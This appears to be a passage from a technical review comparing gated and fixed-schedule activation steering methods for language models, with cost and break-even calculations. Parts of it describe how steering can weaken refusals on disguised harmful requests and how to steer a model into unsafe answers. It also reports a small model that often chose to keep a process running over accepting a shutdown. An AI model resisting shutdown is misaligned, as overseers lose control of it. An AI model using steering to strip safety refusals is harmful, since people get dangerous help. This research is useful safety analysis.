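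Goyal and Daumé explain the result using Qwen's activations, where harmful requests in the unfamiliar form lie much closer to harmless requests than ordinary harmful requests do. A vector that makes the model comply with requests in that region will therefore also make it comply with some harmful ones.

None of the five methods has a gate, so the experiment doesn't measure how gates fail. But the same overlap would affect a gate that reads the same activations. A gate meant to reduce refusals on harmless requests would tend to open on the disguised harmful ones too, and a gate meant to add refusals would tend to stay closed on them.

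Operators can add unfamiliar forms to the calibration data, though Goyal and Daumé warn that this may not help with forms nobody has seen yet. They can also choose whether to steer on unfamiliar prompts by default. COBRAS's support gate turns steering off for these prompts, which is safer when steering weakens a protection, as it does here, but not when steering provides the protection.

Changing the vector is another option. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) proposes a learned correction that removes the part of a steering vector that weakens safety. On four tests of general ability, the corrected vectors mostly scored within a few points of the originals. (The paper calls its method CAST, but it has nothing to do with conditional activation steering.)

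### Probes that read steered activations

Once steering has begun, a gate that keeps reading the model also reads the effects of the steering it triggered. Steering changes the words the model writes, which become input for everything after them. It also directly changes activations at all layers above the point where the operator adds the vector.

The direct effect can be useful. In DSAS, each steered layer has its own classifier. Suppose that, without steering, a token would score 2 at two consecutive steered layers. The gate at the first layer is then 0.88. If a full push there would lower the score at the second layer by 3, the gated push lowers it to $2 - 0.88 \times 3 = -0.64$, and the second gate drops to 0.35. If the lower score means the model is now less likely to write something toxic, the second layer should push less.

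But the score can drop without any such change. If a probe with weights $w$ and bias $b$ reads an activation after steering, its score is

$$w \cdot (h + g\alpha v) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + g\alpha \, (w \cdot v)$$

The last term is present whether or not the push affects the model's output. Bosco and Srinivasan found a direction on Falcon-Mamba that detected harm well but didn't control refusal. Pushing along such a direction would change the probe's reading without changing the behaviour, so the gate would close too early. When the probe and the push are at the same layer, the operator knows every part of the last term and can subtract it.

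Feedback can also hold a gate open after the model has refused, because a refusal usually includes words describing the danger, and a harm detector may respond to them. Eshraghi and colleagues note that this loop's stability depends on the model as well as the gate, so settings that work on one model may be unstable on another.

Moving the probe below the steered layers removes the direct effect of steering on the probe. A transformer computes each layer from the layers beneath it, so a vector added at layer 15 can affect a probe at layer 7 only through the words the model goes on to write. But lower layers may contain less information about the behaviour.

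VERS shows that the text can still shift the probe's readings. Its probe reads each activation at the layer where the vector is added, just before any addition, so earlier steering could affect the reading only through the text. The threshold was set so that the probe would fire at 10% of breaks in unsteered solutions, but with steering on, it fired at 12.1%. Part of the difference may come from the problems, which differed between the two cases. Steering also seems to have had little direct effect on later words. When Vitenko ran 789 steered answers through the model again, with and without the vector, 99.1% of the later token probabilities changed by less than 20%.

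An operator can correct for this shift by setting the threshold while steering is on, as Eshraghi and colleagues do, but must set a new threshold if the steering strength or the kind of text changes. FASB avoids the loop because it reads only unsteered text and stops checking once it starts to steer. But it then can't detect when the answer no longer needs steering, so after a single false alarm it steers everything that follows.

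## Run-time gates compared with fixed positions

A run-time gate leaves most inputs that need no steering unchanged, but applies full steering to the ones it misclassifies. A short fixed schedule applies a smaller amount of steering to all of these inputs. Which method does less damage depends on how often the gate is wrong and how harmful the short intervention is.

### The break-even point

Let $q$ be the share of inputs that need steering, $f$ the share of the other inputs that open the gate by mistake, $D$ the damage that full steering does to one input, and $d$ the smaller damage of a short push. Averaged over all inputs, the damage to those that needed no steering is

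$$\text{gate: } (1-q) \, f D, \qquad \text{short push: } (1-q) \, d$$

The gate does less harm when $f < d/D$. This condition does not depend on the share $q$, so an operator can check it without knowing how common the target inputs are.

Suppose full steering lowers answer quality by 10 points on an input and a short push lowers it by 0.5. On inputs that don't need steering, a gate with a 5% false-alarm rate would then lose as much quality in total as the short push. Of 10,000 requests, suppose 500 need steering. A gate with a 2% false-alarm rate opens on 190 of the other 9,500 and loses 1,900 points. The short push loses half a point on each of the 9,500, or 4,750 in total.

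Missed detections narrow the gate's lead. Suppose full steering adds 100 points of benefit on each request that needs it, the gate catches 80% of such requests, and the short push reaches all of them with 85% of the full effect. The gate then forgoes 10,000 points of benefit and the short push 7,500. Adding the damage brings total losses to 11,900 for the gate and 12,250 for the short push. The comparison now depends on $q$, and with these figures the short push has the lower total loss when more than about 5.7% of requests need steering.

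These sums leave out side effects on the requests that do need steering. That is reasonable for refusal, since a refused request gets no answer that steering could make worse. For truthfulness, the full push would also lower the score by 10 points on each of the 400 requests that the gate catches, while the short push would lower it by half a point on each of 500. That adds 4,000 points to the gate's losses and 250 to the short push's, enough to reverse the result.

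Some of the actual values have been measured. For refusal, the damage to a harmless request is the added chance that the model refuses it. Lee and colleagues found that CAST raised this chance by 1.4 percentage points on Hermes 2 Pro, so a short refusal push would have to raise it by less to compete. Zhu and Zhu tested short safety pushes only on harmful requests, so $d$ is unknown for the behaviour where it matters most.

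In Bao and colleagues' tests of general ability on Qwen 2.5 32B, steering four prompt tokens reduced mathematics accuracy by a quarter as much as steering every token, and MMLU accuracy by 59% as much, even though steering every token had a slightly weaker steering effect. A gate controlling every-token steering would therefore do less damage than four-token steering if its false-alarm rate were below roughly 25% on mathematics and 59% on MMLU. Many gates could achieve this, although CAST's gate failed badly on mathematics in Sheng and colleagues' experiment.

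Under the quadratic law for weak steering, a graded gate with value $g$ causes $g^2$ times the full damage. Such a gate has no single false-alarm rate, so $f$ becomes the average of $g^2$ over inputs that need no steering. A gate that stays at 0.1 on all of these inputs causes 1% of the full damage, and one that stays at 0.5 causes 25%.

### Decisions and running properties

A model usually commits to refusing in its first few words, while toxicity can appear anywhere in a text. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats refusal as a single decision point and toxicity as a property of the continuation. This suggests steering briefly at the start for refusal and using a token-level gate for toxicity, but the evidence for this division is mixed.

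Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, steered Mistral 7B Instruct at the first generation step only. This worked for safe answers and formal style, which the model produces by default, but almost never for changing the language. In one case, when asked in English for two types of desert biome and steered towards Italian, the model began with "Due", the Italian for "two", then continued as if it were the English word, giving "Due to the arid climate". Stronger steering at the first step produced answers to the same question in French and Spanish.

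Removing a refusal also took more than one step. The unsteered model declined to answer a question about misusing a prescription painkiller. Steering it towards unsafe answers at only the first step changed the opening to "To answer your question directly", but the model then gave cautions, and the safety classifier rated the answer safe at every strength from 1 to 4. Constant steering made the answer unsafe at strength 1. In a model trained to refuse, brief steering may therefore be enough to start a refusal but not to stop one.

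Whether brief steering is enough seems to depend on whether the text stays on course by itself once it has started. A refusal does, and so does an answer that is already several words into Italian. In the earlier tests of random and block steering, steering only an opening window produced almost all of the effect on toxicity but much less of the effect on fear, which neutral text tends to lose again. Those continuations were short, and Zhu and Zhu capped their tests of safety, sentiment and politeness at 512 tokens. These tests don't show how well brief steering would work on tasks that need control at several stages.

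A good detector is also more useful when few inputs need steering, because without one, almost all the side effects fall on the other inputs. If an operator wants every answer in Italian, a prompt-level gate has no prompts to exclude, and the only choice is how long to steer.

### Setting the strength with a trial push

Dynamic Activation Composition, proposed by Scalena and colleagues, determines during generation how long to keep steering. At each token, it measures how much strong steering would change the model's prediction, instead of using a classifier.

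The vectors come from 30 pairs of prompts, each with four worked examples that show the property or its opposite. The researchers subtract the average attention-head outputs of one group from those of the other, separately for each generation step, and add the result at every head in every layer. The strength is then set as follows:

1. Predict the next token without steering.
2. Predict it again with the vector at strength 2.
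3. From each prediction, keep the likeliest tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, such as 50%.
4. Pool the two sets of tokens and rescale both predictions to cover only the pool.
5. Use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rescaled predictions as the strength, up to a maximum of 2.

In symbols, with $\tilde{p}_i$ as the unsteered prediction at step $i$ and $\tilde{p}_i^{+}$ as the steered one,

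$$\alpha_i = \min \left\{ \text{KL}(\tilde{p}_i \, \| \, \tilde{p}_i^{+}), \; 2 \right\}$$

Suppose the pool at the first step holds "Two" and "Due", with rescaled probabilities of 90% and 10% before steering and 10% and 90% after. The divergence is $0.8 \ln 9 \approx 1.76$, so the push is close to the maximum. A few Italian words later, both predictions may give more than half their probability to the same word. The pool then contains only that word, the divergence is zero, and the method doesn't steer.

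Scalena and colleagues combined unsafe answers with each of four languages, and informal style with Italian and French, giving each property its own strength. In most combinations, their method best balanced showing both properties with keeping perplexity low. The constant, fading and first-step schedules each ran at the best strength found for them, so poor tuning doesn't explain the result. Worked examples in the prompt did worse because the model adopted the language but mostly ignored the other property.

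The average steering strength fell sharply after the first few tokens, so the method worked much like steering only a short prefix, except that it could start again later. When the target was unsafe answers, the strength rose at later words closely tied to the request.

The share of probability in step 3 still has to be chosen with some care. A large share fills the pool with tokens that are unlikely under both predictions, which lowers the divergence. At 95%, one answer that should have been in French stayed in English.

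The method adds computation because a straightforward implementation runs the model three times per token for one property and four times for two. It runs the model once unsteered, once for each trial push and once at the chosen strengths. The experiments covered a single model and measured side effects only as perplexity, with no control set and no test of knowledge.

A control set would matter here, because the rule detects whether steering would have an effect, not whether the input needs it. With a refusal vector, a trial steering step on a harmless recipe request might change the first word from "Sure" to "Sorry". The divergence would be large, so the method would steer strongly where steering does the most harm. The method limits how long steering lasts on an input, but something else has to choose which inputs to steer.

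Zhu and Zhu found that the method of Scalena and colleagues had no consistent advantage over steering a short prefix. They kept the original maximum of 2 but scaled their vectors to length 1, whereas Scalena and colleagues added unscaled differences at every head. The same maximum can therefore produce much weaker steering, so the comparison may understate what the method can do.

### Learned gates for several properties

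Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, replace the trial pushes with training. For each property $a$ and layer $\ell$, a linear function of the activation sets the strength:

$$\alpha_\ell^{(a)} = w_\ell^{(a)} \cdot h_\ell + b_\ell^{(a)}$$

Training keeps the steering directions fixed and adjusts only $w$ and $b$ to make example answers with the desired properties more likely. The strength has no upper or lower limit, so it can become negative and reverse the steering direction.

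Gates trained separately didn't combine well, because each gate received activations that steering for the other property had already changed. Training them together fixed much of this. Across nine models and 126 pairs of a language and a behaviour, jointly trained gates scored 82.5 out of 100 on a measure that combines both properties with relevance. Prompting scored 72.4, separately trained gates 64.8 and steering at constant strength 49.6.

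On two Llama models, average accuracy on four tests of knowledge and reasoning was 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with joint gates and 41.6% with constant strength. The learned strengths concentrated at particular tokens and layers, which probably explains part of the gates' advantage over constant strength. But the gates aren't trained to close on unrelated inputs, and a penalty that stops them from shrinking to nothing also pulls them towards the best constant strength. Accuracy still fell by about seven points with the gates, so adding a control set, as DSAS does, might help.

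### Data, tuning and running costs

| Method | Data needed | Offline tuning | Added cost per generated token | Response to later drift | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Harmful and harmless prompts, response openings | Threshold, layers, strength | One vector addition if the gate is open | None | Opens on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones |
| DSAS | Source, target and control sentences | Overall strength | One dot product per steered layer | Yes | Pushes text unlike its training data |
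| CLABS | Texts with and without the behaviour, an SAE | Strength, budget, controller settings | One dot product | Yes, with memory of recent tokens | Budget doesn't carry over to other kinds of text |
| Dynamic Activation Composition | Contrasting worked examples | Share of probability to keep | Two extra passes, plus one per further property | Yes | Steers wherever steering has an effect |
| Jointly trained gates | Answers that show all the properties together | Training for each combination | One dot product per layer and property | Yes | No training to stay closed on unrelated inputs |
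| PIXEL | Paired instructions, scored examples | Scan of layers and positions | None after the chosen position | None | Pushes nearly every prompt hard |
| Prefix Steering | Contrasting examples | Layer, strength, length | None after the prefix | None | Steers harmless requests too |
| Prompt-only vector | Instructions with model-written answers | One search per model and layer | None | None | Weak effect in long prompts |

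Reading the model's state takes very little computation unless the method needs extra passes. Eshraghi and colleagues estimate that their gates require about a millionth of the arithmetic in a forward pass. Steering can still be slow in ordinary software. On one H100 graphics processor, Belitsky and colleagues measured about 15 milliseconds per token with continuous activation steering and about 10 with either no steering or a single edit to the cache. At those speeds, a 500-token answer takes about 7.5 seconds with continuous steering and 5 without it. Adding a vector takes almost no computation, so most of the delay presumably comes from interrupting the model at every token, and better code could reduce it.

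### Combining a gate with a short push

An operator could use a prompt-level gate to choose which responses to steer, and then steer only a short prefix of each one. The damage to other inputs would then be only $(1-q) f d$. The benefit would also shrink, because the gate would miss some requests that need steering and the push would be weaker on the rest. The table continues the illustrative example and gives benefit minus damage in points per 10,000 requests, again leaving out side effects on requests that need steering.

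| Requests that need steering | Gate with full push | Short push on every request | Gate with short push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,020 | 3,550 | 6,701 |
| 5% | 38,100 | 37,750 | 33,905 |
| 20% | 158,400 | 166,000 | 135,920 |

With these figures, the combination is best only when the target requests are rare, as harmful requests usually are on an ordinary service.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) is the closest tested example. In simulated scenarios, a very small model chose between accepting a shutdown (STOP) and leaving a process running (KEEP). A classifier first estimated whether the prompt was about a shutdown. If so, and if the model's answer was KEEP, the procedure tried five steering strengths at the final prompt token. It accepted the weakest one that switched the answer to STOP without moving much probability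 away from the two valid answers. If none met both conditions, the procedure left the original answer unchanged.

On held-out scenarios, the classifier caught 72 of 96 shutdowns and raised 8 false alarms on 96 controls. Steering was the weaker step. Of 84 cases in which the classifier had fired correctly and the model preferred KEEP, steering switched only two. No control answer changed, but the rule accepts a push only if it turns KEEP into STOP, and the control tasks have neither option. The unchanged answers may therefore be a product of the acceptance rule and only weak evidence that the push was harmless. Each trial also ended with a single choice between two letters, so there was no later text in which to compare a short push with a long one.

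Valentino and colleagues use another closely related method in their work on syllogisms. Their adapted CAST reads the prompt and steers only its last token, but it always adds or subtracts the vector, so it steers every input.

No published experiment appears to have tested a prompt-level gate with a short prefix on free-form text. The test would need only one vector and four conditions (short and full steering, each with and without the gate). The prompts would have to include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to measure both the false-alarm rate and the missing value of $d$.
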